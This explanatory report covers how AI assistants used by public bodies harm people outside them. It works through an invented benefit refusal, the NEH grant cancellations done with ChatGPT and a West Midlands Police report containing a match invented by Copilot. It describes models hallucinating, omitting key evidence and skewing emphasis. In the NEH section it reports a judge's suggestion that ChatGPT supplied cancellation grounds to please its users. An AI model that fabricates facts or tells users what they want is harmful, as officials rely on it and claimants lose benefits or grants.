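# Tracing public harm from AI assistants used inside institutions

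## How AI used inside an institution affects people outside it

Public bodies in many countries give their staff AI systems that summarise files, sort cases, draft letters and answer questions about policy. An internal assistant is one that only the institution's staff use. The people its work affects cannot use it themselves, and often nobody tells them it exists. Courts, auditors, inspectorates, regulators, legislatures, journalists and the affected people themselves (overseers) can check a public body, but they mostly work from the documents it hands over. Those documents look much the same whether an official wrote them alone or with AI help.

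### A refused claim

In an invented case, a woman claims a disability benefit that the law grants to anyone who cannot walk more than 50 metres on most days. The evidence of how far she can walk is in a hospital consultant's letter in her 140-page file. The consultant wrote that she can walk 200 metres on a good day and, in the next sentence, that good days come about once a week and she otherwise manages 20 metres.

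The official who has her claim must decide thirty others that week, so he loads the file into the agency's assistant. The prompt (the instructions and material given to a model) comes from a template that a manager wrote months ago. In it, the manager requested a one-page summary with "the greatest distance the claimant can walk". The summary includes the line "Consultant confirms claimant can walk 200 metres". The official copies the line into his decision note, changes a word or two and refuses the claim. The claimant receives a letter stating that, on the medical evidence, she can walk 200 metres. She loses the money and has to appeal to get it back.

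The case has passed from the source file to the prompt, the output, the official's own document, the decision and finally the claimant's bank account, and nobody involved has seen every step.

| Person | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The refusal letter and her own copies of the medical letters | The summary, the prompt, or whether any software came between her file and the refusal |
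| Official | The summary and, if he opens it, the whole file | What the summary lacks, unless he reads the file; how the template works on his colleagues' cases |
| Manager | The template and monthly totals of decisions | The individual files and outputs |
| Vendor | The model and perhaps some usage data | The decision and its effect on the claimant |
| Appeal judge | The file, the decision note and the letter | The summary and the prompt, unless the agency kept them and discloses them |

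The claimant can tell at once that the refusal is wrong, but she knows less than anyone about what caused it and will probably assume that the official misread the letter. A judge who reads the whole file may well award her the benefit, but the template will stay the same for every other claimant whose condition varies from day to day.

Real agencies are close to this arrangement. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes how New Hampshire's unemployment agency was exploring chatbots that would question both sides of a contested claim and summarise the answers for human reviewers. In the United Kingdom, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on public-sector AI for *Fault Lines* (2026). One interviewee described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the output "called out something completely different". The interviewee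 said that if the social worker had not read it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

### Use, effect and responsibility

Asking whether "AI caused" the refusal combines three questions: whether anyone used an assistant, whether its output changed the outcome, and who is responsible. Detection means establishing that staff used an assistant, or that people were harmed, in a given decision or set of decisions. Attribution means establishing how much the output changed the outcome and who is responsible.

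Evidence of use can come from software licences, access records, an odd phrase in a letter or an official's admission. Even the agency may lack this evidence, so a council that denies using AI in social care may be sincerely mistaken. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that council staff use ChatGPT "secretly" and paste internal case notes into it, and one said their own council's traffic to the site was growing by well over a thousand users a month.

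Proof that an official used the assistant shows little about whether it affected the decision. He might have read all 140 pages and made up his mind before using it, only to save himself typing. Responsibility to the claimant can be clear even when the assistant's effect is not, because the agency owes the claimant a correct decision however the wrong one arose. Responsibility inside the institution is often less clear. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, name three parties who might be responsible: the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. In the invented case there is a fourth, the manager whose template asked for the wrong distance. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing an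 AI system lack the authority or the capability to act.

### The effect in one case

Write Y = 1 if the claimant gets the benefit and Y = 0 if she does not. Two outcomes were possible for her: Y(with), the decision that the official makes with the assistant, and Y(without), the decision that he would have made on the same file on the same day without it. The causal effect of the assistant in her case is the difference:

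effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

If the official would have found the consultant's second sentence by himself, the effect is 0 − 1 = −1, and she lost the benefit because of the assistant. If he would have skimmed the file and missed the sentence anyway, the effect is 0 − 0 = 0, even though the summary was just as faulty.

To judge how an assistant affected a decision, we need to compare it with what the official would have decided without the assistant, or with what he would have decided if its output had been different. These two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose an official denies a claimant's benefit after reading a faulty AI summary of her file, but without a summary he would have skimmed the file and denied the benefit anyway. The faulty summary made no difference compared with no summary, but with a correct summary she would have received the benefit. The agency's lawyer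 will prefer the first comparison and the claimant's lawyer the second, so a finding about "the effect of the AI" means little until someone states which comparison it uses.

The official decided once, with the summary in front of him, so no one can observe what he would have decided without it. If asked later, he can only guess, and he has an interest in the answer. Giving him the file again does not help, because he now knows about the second sentence. Any statement about how the summary affected her single case is therefore an inference.

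An assistant's average effect is easier to measure than its effect on a particular person. Suppose an agency randomly selects half of 10,000 claims for officials to handle with the assistant. If 61 percent of claimants succeed without it and 58 percent succeed with it, the assistant lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points, give or take 2 for chance, because random selection leaves no other systematic difference between the groups. That is about 150 fewer awards among the 5,000 people whose claims were handled with the assistant, but the comparison does not show who was harmed or how many. The result would be the same if 400 people lost a benefit because of the assistant and 250 others gained one.

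### Four kinds of harm

If the assistant had written that the claimant works as a postal carrier when her file contained nothing of the sort, that would have been a hallucination, which is a false statement, such as an invented source or event, that a model presents as fact. False statements leave the clearest trace, because anyone with the output and the file can compare the two. If the statement reaches the refusal letter, the claimant can spot it without seeing either. But the trace lasts only until someone changes the wording. In the opinion piece *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins, a British practitioner with a background in policing and safeguarding, observes that a reviewer's correction usually leaves no mark on the file. An agency may then be unable to tell a reliable tool from one whose errors careful staff keep correcting.

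The invented summary failed in another way, by omission. The consultant did write "200 metres", so the summary contains no wrong word to find. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in judicial work, contains a similar example. A summary of a court opinion correctly gave the holding, that a contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the capacity to decide, but left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's rebuttal and a note that the plaintiff's filing remained procedurally valid. The expert annotator called the summary "directionally correct" but rejected it, while the language model under test accepted it. To catch an omission, a reader needs the source and some idea of what the summary should include.

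How often omissions change decisions is much less certain. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with a model playing a non-expert reader who forms a plan based on an AI answer. The plans were harmful in 20 percent of cases in the comparison condition and in 20 to 23 percent in the others, even though some answers in those conditions lacked critical information. Chance could not readily explain one of the differences, but it could explain the rest. The paper attributes this weak result to the reader, a capable model that filled the gaps from its own knowledge, and leaves open whether human readers would do the same. The result provides limited reassurance about a benefits office, because general knowledge can't tell an official how often a particular claimant has a good day.

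Emphasis can mislead even when nothing is left out. The summary might have opened with the 200 metres and mentioned the bad days in a subordinate clause at the foot of the page. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on British policing, give the example of a model that describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" where it would call another's "distressed". Hopkins has seen a related risk in drafts that turn a speaker's hesitation into confident administrative prose. A single file gives almost no sign of this, and two fair-minded readers may disagree about whether the wording is skewed at all. People can find the pattern by comparing many outputs, or by running the model twice on inputs that differ in one detail.

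If the agency decides 40,000 claims a year and the template causes one claimant in 200 to lose an award, 200 people a year lose money. Each appeal appears to involve an ordinary mistake by a busy official. Officials working without the template also make mistakes, but these are scattered across claimants, while the template's mistakes repeatedly affect people with fluctuating conditions. That pattern is strong evidence of the template's effect, but finding it requires comparing decisions, which a tribunal hearing one appeal at a time does not do. Relins and Birks add that agencies may not class such a use as risky. Summarising an incident report seems clerical, but a supervisor may rely on the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

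### What a signature shows

Agencies commonly respond to these worries by requiring a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the output or make the final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from looser arrangements in which people step in only for exceptions, or review overall performance and so notice harm to individuals late. The agency in the invented case had the strict version, and an official made and signed the decision.

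Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. It covers two errors, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from research on human factors: people follow incorrect advice, and they overlook problems that the machine did not flag. The second error matters more for summaries. In medicine, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts from automation bias that if an AI system omits a finding, the clinician will not catch it independently.

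Experiments have found that people accept wrong suggestions from AI, but the results are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested domain experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did had recruited online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced benefits official resembles the experts, but he also has thirty files to decide, and checking the AI's work means reading 140 pages, the kind of extra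 effort that reduced corrections in the first experiment.

Relins and Birks think that the rule is incoherent for this sort of work. They argue that a reviewer can add context that a risk-scoring tool lacked, but can find an error in a summary only by already knowing the right analysis or redoing it, which is the work the tool was meant to save. This goes a little too far. A page reference beside the words "200 metres" would have let the official find the passage in the letter within seconds, and he would have seen the mistake when he read the next sentence. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* supports this, finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Relins and Birks's argument does hold for material left out of the summary entirely, because there is nothing to attach a reference to.

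So a signature shows that a named person approved the decision on a certain date, but not whether he opened the file. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that a person can remain responsible for a decision while the system shifts the attention and confidence that went into it. The signature also doesn't show that the assistant influenced the decision. The social worker in Lyu and colleagues' interviews used one, read the result and rejected it. To distinguish her from the official in the invented case, an overseer would need to know what each of them opened and how each changed the draft, which a provenance log can record.

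Shorey reports the information scholar Ben Green's view that emphasizing human oversight shifts responsibility to workers from the companies that make the tools and the institutions that deploy them. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a harsher version of this view, that oversight policies "create a loophole" through which agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm.

### How widely governments use these tools

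The available figures give the number of AI tools and users, but not the number of decisions made with those tools. In the United States, federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI "use cases". The Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, examined the inventories of 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) and found 571 use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Those involving generative AI, the kind that writes text, rose from 32 to 282. Of the 282, 61 percent were for internal support, such as summarising reports and improving written communications, and more than half were still in planning or development.

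The 2025 inventory is much larger. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 use cases, including 445 that agencies labelled "high-impact" and 102 that ran on a version of Copilot. The outlet puts the growth since 2024 at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent, because they use different totals for 2024. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had changed its reporting more than its practice. An official quoted by FedScoop gave a better sign of everyday use, saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The civilian inventory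 does not cover the Defense Department, where GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) records 378 use cases as of February.

These totals probably undercount internal assistants. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions for the inventory, lets agencies report common uses of commercial products collectively, in a single entry, however many offices share them. Common uses include summarising long reports, generating first drafts and searching agency information. High-impact uses still need their own entries, but that label now depends on whether the output serves as "the principal basis" for a decision. Brookings notes that the earlier test also covered tools that "significantly influence" a decision. The official in the invented case could say in good faith that he based his refusal on the medical evidence,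 so his use of the assistant might not count as high-impact.

Agencies presumed 110 AI uses to be high-impact and then ruled that they were not. Many gave the "principal basis" test as the reason, according to Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that when a tool informs a human, its share in the decision "can be really hard to tell". She would instead ask whether the tool is part of the process at all. Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on how agencies manage the risks.

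AI use has spread similarly in other countries. New Zealand's Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 use cases at 59 organisations, up from 272 at 70 in the previous survey. Agencies intended most of them to help their own staff. In a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, 74 percent said they use AI (Euronews, 2026). The widest comparison is the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which uses data from 2023 and 2024 and excludes the United States and Germany. Of 36 member countries, 35 used AI somewhere in government, 15 used generative AI to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 used it to help draft policy documents. Eleven had a formal standard for disclosing the algorithms they use, and six kept an open register of them.

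## US humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums, universities and other recipients in the United States learned by email that they had lost their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. The grants were worth more than $100 million. The emails did not mention AI. An official first explained in January 2026, when lawyers for the grantees questioned him under oath, that he had put the descriptions of 1,162 grants through ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling them.

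Three associations of scholars sued the government in May 2025, and the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees filed a separate suit that month. The court joined the two cases, and the plaintiffs won on 7 May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the cancellations from internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Although ChatGPT is a public product, it worked here as an internal assistant because the grantees could see neither the question put to it nor its answers.

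### From staff ratings to cancellation notices

NEH normally awards a grant after outside experts, its own staff and an advisory council have assessed the application. It almost never cancels one. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and in the examples he remembered the grantee had broken the terms of the award.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with these subjects, but a rating alone did not cancel an award.

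On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, met NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government before that year. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay". He called the words "Detection Codes" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), the list had no equivalent terms for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants". About $322 million of the grant money was still unspent, and Cavanaugh wrote that it "can presumably be clawed back".

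Wolfson sent over the staff ratings the next day. For each of the 1,162 grants that staff had rated "N/A", Fox submitted the short description to ChatGPT with the same prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a "Yes" or "No" and a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never opened the grant applications.

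One grant description was for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI", without explaining how the project related to DEI. Another grant would have paid the Boston Symphony Orchestra to digitise ageing tapes of Boston Pops concerts broadcast between 1958 and 1979. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because preserving the tapes would share "valuable cultural heritage". The answers didn't invent facts about the projects, but they mislabelled them, and anyone who read the labels beside the descriptions could have caught the mistakes.

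Fox then merged the two sets of results. He marked every grant that staff had rated low, medium or high as "Yes" for DEI, which erased the staff's distinctions. A column headed "DEI Rationale" contained either a note that NEH had identified the DEI involvement or ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word. The merged spreadsheet, emailed on 17 March, marked 1,057 grants as DEI.

McDonald, the head of the agency, received the lists, but nobody told him that Fox had used ChatGPT to write the rationales. He noticed that some were weak. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that several made no sense and said that one "mischaracterizes the grant". He also testified that AI was not an appropriate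 tool for choosing grants to cancel.

Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April from an email account outside NEH's official system. The wording was standard, and grantees read that their award "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. The notices did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. McDonald's name was at the bottom, but he had not typed it, and McMahon called it "a fig leaf". A grantee who asked NEH for the real reason would have learned little. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

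### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

The evidence came out because American courts can demand to see what an agency relied on. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on challenging agency decisions, a court must review a decision on "the whole record". Courts take this record, called the administrative record, to mean everything the decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". The rule exists because a court has to judge the reasons the agency had at the time, which it cannot do if officials hand over only convenient papers or think of better reasons afterwards. Because indirect consideration counts, a chatbot's answer can belong to the record even if the person who signs the decision never saw it, as long as it fed into something the decision-makers used. The same rule applies when a court reviews a regulation.

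However, an agency assembles its own record, and the first one the government produced in this case held only 27 documents, all from NEH. In December 2025 the judge ruled that this could not be the whole record. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case summary with the court's docket, lists the reasons, which were noticeable without suspecting that a chatbot had been used. The record was remarkably small for some 1,400 cancellations. It held nothing from DOGE, although McDonald had stated under oath that DOGE took a central part. It also lacked a spreadsheet that officials had edited together, attachments to the emails approving the cancellations, and any explanation, written at the time, of who had chosen the grants and how.

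The judge ordered the government to search DOGE's files as well as NEH's, and let the plaintiffs question officials under oath in depositions. The government produced about 3,700 documents in January 2026. It held back 96 more as legally privileged, but the judge ordered it to release those too. Lawyers questioned Cavanaugh on 23 January and Fox on 28 January. Fox confirmed what he had asked ChatGPT and why.

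ChatGPT's answers may have been in the court file all along. In the list of exhibits that ACLS (the American Council of Learned Societies) put online, the ChatGPT spreadsheet has the file number AR_000024. The docket shows that the plaintiffs attached a document with that number to a letter in September 2025, months before the depositions. McMahon writes that the first record contained nothing reflecting the use of AI. Both can be true if that version of the spreadsheet included the rationales but didn't show where they came from. In that case, the output was not enough to detect the use of ChatGPT without the prompt, which survived in Fox's own spreadsheet, and the testimony of the man who wrote that prompt.

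Besides the whole-record rule, the plaintiffs had discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. The judge had decided in September that this was mainly a free-speech case under the First Amendment, which entitled them to evidence beyond the administrative record. The woman refused a disability benefit in the earlier example would probably have no such claim, and no national associations to pay for the lawyers. Even with a free-speech claim and paid lawyers, the plaintiffs needed nine months and repeated court orders. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the summary of the companion case, records an order in which the judge said she was "quite tired of your discovery disputes".

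McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used the messaging app Signal, which had already deleted some of their messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions, but McMahon refused because they had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. They could do without the messages because Fox had kept his spreadsheets. If he had typed his questions into ChatGPT and recorded only a list of grants to cancel, the case for AI involvement might have depended on his memory.

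### Whether ChatGPT changed the outcome

The best evidence that ChatGPT influenced the cancellations comes from the grants it flagged as related to DEI after staff had rated them "N/A". The staff, who knew the agency's work, had seen no connection with DEI in these projects. The DEI label came from ChatGPT alone, and Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep.

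The American Council of Learned Societies explains that the 1,057 grants identified as related to DEI include the ones flagged by staff. McMahon's wording sounds as if ChatGPT had flagged them all, because the phrase "were identified as related to DEI in this manner" follows a discussion of a series of ChatGPT's answers. Neither document gives the number that ChatGPT flagged. Fox's rationale column would allow an exact count, because it shows which labels came from NEH and which from ChatGPT.

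The published totals allow an estimate of how many grants ChatGPT and staff each flagged. The plaintiffs say that neither had flagged about 400 of the grants. These must all come from the 1,162 that staff rated "N/A", which leaves about 760 that ChatGPT flagged and about 300 that staff flagged. A second estimate uses the judgment's figures of about 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists and about 40 spared. If the 40 are additional to the 1,477, ChatGPT flagged about 700 and staff about 355.

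| Group | Estimated number of grants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by staff | 300 to 355 | Marked DEI and cancelled |
| Rated "N/A" by staff, flagged by ChatGPT | 700 to 760 | Marked DEI and cancelled |
| Flagged by neither | 400 to 460 | About 40 kept, the rest cancelled |

On either estimate, around half of the cancelled grants had a DEI label that came only from ChatGPT. The strongest evidence against ChatGPT's importance is that DOGE also cancelled about nine in ten of the grants for which ChatGPT had answered "No" (last row of the table). Fox and Cavanaugh treated awards from the Biden years as wasteful unless they matched the new administration's priorities. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate".

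If ChatGPT had answered "No" for all of the 700 to 760 grants, and DOGE had spared them at the same rate as the others ChatGPT had cleared, roughly 60 to 75 would have survived. The true figure could be quite different because the two groups of grants differed. McDonald and Wolfson could ask to keep a grant only if it concerned the American Revolution or if cancelling it "would not reflect well" on the administration, and a history of Roman law or a set of Boston Pops tapes might have had a better chance than most. Still, the comparison suggests that ChatGPT's "Yes" decided the outcome for dozens of grants rather than hundreds.

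Considering what Fox could have done without a chatbot leads to a similar conclusion. He already had his keyword list and his "Biden Grants", and could have used those to choose which grants to cancel. If the staff ratings had decided the cancellations, more than 1,100 grants might have continued. But that difference results from Fox and Cavanaugh's decision to go beyond the staff's list, which they did partly with ChatGPT.

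McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them to please its users. If so, the answers mattered less, because the rationales would mostly reflect what Fox and Cavanaugh already intended. The results only partly support this, since ChatGPT answered "No" for more than a third of the 1,162 grants and so was not simply agreeing. The words "relate at all" also set a bar low enough to explain many of the "Yes" answers. McMahon's suggestion is more plausible if Fox submitted the descriptions in one long conversation, where earlier requests could influence later answers, than if he submitted each in a new one, but the judgment does not establish which he did. Running the same descriptions again with a neutral question would be a better test.

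ChatGPT clearly produced written reasons quickly. Within days, Fox had one beside each of hundreds of grants that the agency's own staff had cleared. McDonald then argued about those reasons, one grant at a time, with people who had already decided to move quickly. Fox sent the first notices one day before completing his first month in government.

### The "intermediary step" argument

The government's lawyers argued that if the grants were sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT did the sorting. Fox described its answers as just an "intermediary step". This has some merit as an account of what caused the cancellations, since ChatGPT's answers went through people who would probably have cancelled most of the grants anyway. It is a weak defence, though, because either Fox and Cavanaugh made up their own minds, and the reasons were theirs, or they let a chatbot decide for them.

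McMahon rejected the argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test that each grant had to pass. It then used ChatGPT's answers to justify cancelling grants. Neither Fox nor the lawyers could name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. Fox defended the answers in his deposition. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. When asked why the film was DEI, Fox said it was "focused on a singular race."

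She therefore held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the government to lawyers whose briefs cite cases invented by a chatbot. Courts punish those lawyers and do not accept "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" as an excuse.

This approach meant the court did not have to answer most of the counterfactual questions, such as which grants would have survived without ChatGPT. It was enough that officials had cancelled grants on the basis of the labels, whether or not the labels were right. The Boston Pops tapes had nothing to do with DEI and the Colfax documentary arguably did, but both grantees had lost money because officials believed their projects expressed a disfavoured view. The court found that this violated the First Amendment.

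The court also found unlawful discrimination under the Fifth Amendment, and ChatGPT's explanations helped the plaintiffs a great deal. In hundreds of cases, the court found, the rationale gave race, sex or another protected characteristic as the only reason for the label. McMahon compares two projects about veterans. ChatGPT flagged a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but cleared a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". The projects differ in more than ethnicity, so this is weaker evidence than a paired test, in which the two inputs differ in a single detail. But an official reviewing the list by hand might have left no reasons. The scholarly associations added their discrimination claim only after obtaining this material in discovery.

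The holding has limited reach because it comes from a single trial court, whose rulings do not bind other judges, and the facts were extreme. McMahon stressed that there was no evidence of "any meaningful review" of the rationales. An agency whose staff check each output and sometimes reject it could argue that it never adopted the AI's rationales as its own. The grantees would also have won without the holding, because the court found that DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. That made every cancellation void, including those of grants that ChatGPT had cleared.

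The court did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the source of the whole-record rule. Recent Supreme Court emergency orders have made it doubtful that ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants. That could make discovery harder to get for grantees who have no constitutional claim.

### The appeal and the money

The court ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from moving the money elsewhere because of the cancellations, but it did not order immediate payment. Claims that the government owes money under a contract generally belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims, and McMahon accepted that grantees might have to go there to enforce payment. In August, an appeals court ruled similarly in another dispute, blocking a wider freeze on grants but holding that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out (Guillén,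 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

The government appealed the humanities judgment on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still open in late August. On 5 August the judge told the government to set aside 2.5 percent of the grant money for the plaintiffs' possible legal fees. Their lawyers had requested 15 percent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, one of her reasons was that every dollar withheld would be unavailable for the work NEH had approved. She evidently expected the rest to reach the grantees.

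Relief will come late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. The grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and the judgment came a week after it would have ended.

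## An invented football match in a British police report

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham. A local safety group had barred Maccabi supporters from attending, on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a written report to that group, the force described Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place. Someone at the force had got the false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

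### The advice to the safety group

Safety advisory groups bring together police, council officials and others to advise on safety at sports grounds and public events. Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible for the decision on away fans, but the group relied on the police for its account of the risks.

The police had good reason to expect trouble. In early September they received intelligence of tension in Birmingham over the match, including calls for people to "arm themselves". They had also dealt with serious disorder by fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw in 2023. Even so, they first planned for Maccabi's supporters to come. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, says the "tipping point" was the force's assessment of the violence in Amsterdam around Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024.

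A West Midlands officer discussed those events with Dutch police commanders by video on 1 October. According to the force, the Dutch said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. Dutch police later confirmed the remark but told the committee they had meant the confrontation between fans and locals, not only the fans' behaviour.

On 7 October the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, briefed the safety group in person. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) examined this briefing and later ones. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, set out his preliminary findings in a letter to the Home Secretary. He judged the commander's briefing materially accurate, although another officer had got the number of burned Palestinian flags wrong.

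The next day the gold commander, who set the overall strategy, recommended that the group review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair replied that there had been "challenge" to the idea and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander answered by letter on 10 October, describing well-organised disorder in Amsterdam aimed at Muslim communities, with people thrown into the river. Dutch police dispute both claims.

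The group met again on 16 October. Other officers briefed it and did not repeat the false claims in the letter. The group decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. The Prime Minister called this "the wrong decision", and the government pressed for other options.

The gold commander then asked for another meeting, on 24 October. The chair wanted "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and asked for a written report with information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The silver commander wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The report repeated the errors in the 10 October letter and added others, including the match against West Ham. The ban remained in place.

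### How the Copilot search came to light

Someone leaked the report to the media, and on 23 November *The Sunday Times* published an article in which Dutch police said they did not recognise parts of the report's account. Cooke criticised the force for sharing the report with the group before removing sensitive intelligence. Yet the leak disclosed a document that the Home Affairs Committee had not obtained in full through a formal request. The committee had written to the force on 4 November to ask about its risk assessment, and the force sent only a partial account in its reply of 21 November.

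The errors about Amsterdam were hard to spot without asking the Dutch, but anyone could look up Maccabi's past fixtures and see that the West Ham match was invented. Like an invented source in a policy document, the match suggested that someone had used AI but did not prove it. An officer can also make such a mistake by misreading a web page or trusting an inaccurate one, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave explanations of that kind.

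At a committee hearing on 1 December, Guildford attributed the match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. He returned on 6 January 2026 and told the MPs the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. He said the match came from a Google search and that West Midlands Police "do not use AI".

Meanwhile, Cooke's inspectors were examining the same report at the Home Secretary's request. They gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Guildford told them, too, that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force contradicted him, saying the match came from a Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination".

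Guildford wrote to the Home Affairs Committee on 12 January to correct his evidence, two days before the government published Cooke's letter. He said he had learned of the Copilot search while the force was responding to the inspection. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier. The committee said his failure to find out showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

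The hearings alone might have left the public with the Google explanation. MPs could question the chief constable, Guildford, but he did not know what had happened, so his answer was wrong even if it was honest. The inspectors also spoke to people closer to the work, one of whom knew. The committee's questions still made it harder for the force to leave the matter vague, because Guildford had to explain the match twice in public.

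The inspectors had less success with the video meeting of 1 October. Nobody recorded it, and the accounts of what the Dutch police said differ. The West Midlands officer took notes by hand, wrote them up as an email and threw the notes away. The inspectors could read the email but could not check what he might have added or left out. Cooke also received no evidence of notes made at the time for several other key documents, which officers had written much later.

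Neither Cooke nor the committee quotes the Copilot prompt or its answer, or gives the date of the search. In the humanities grants case, Fox's spreadsheet preserved the wording of his question, so the judge could assess how vague it was. In the police case, the interviewee's statement and Guildford's later confirmation establish that someone used Copilot, but show little about what that person asked for or how the answer got into the report.

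### What the dates rule out

On 16 October, the safety group decided to bar the fans. It received the report with the invented match later, for its meeting on 24 October. The match therefore cannot have persuaded the group to impose the ban unless someone had mentioned it earlier. The inspectors reviewed recordings of the group's two meetings and ruled out that anyone had done so there. Cooke confirms that the 16 October briefing contained none of the later report's other errors.

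Some later accounts are unclear about this order of events. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, is looking into the case. In an August update, it said the briefing presented on 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" (IOPC, 2026). The briefing could have supported the decision to keep the ban, but the group had made the original decision eight days earlier.

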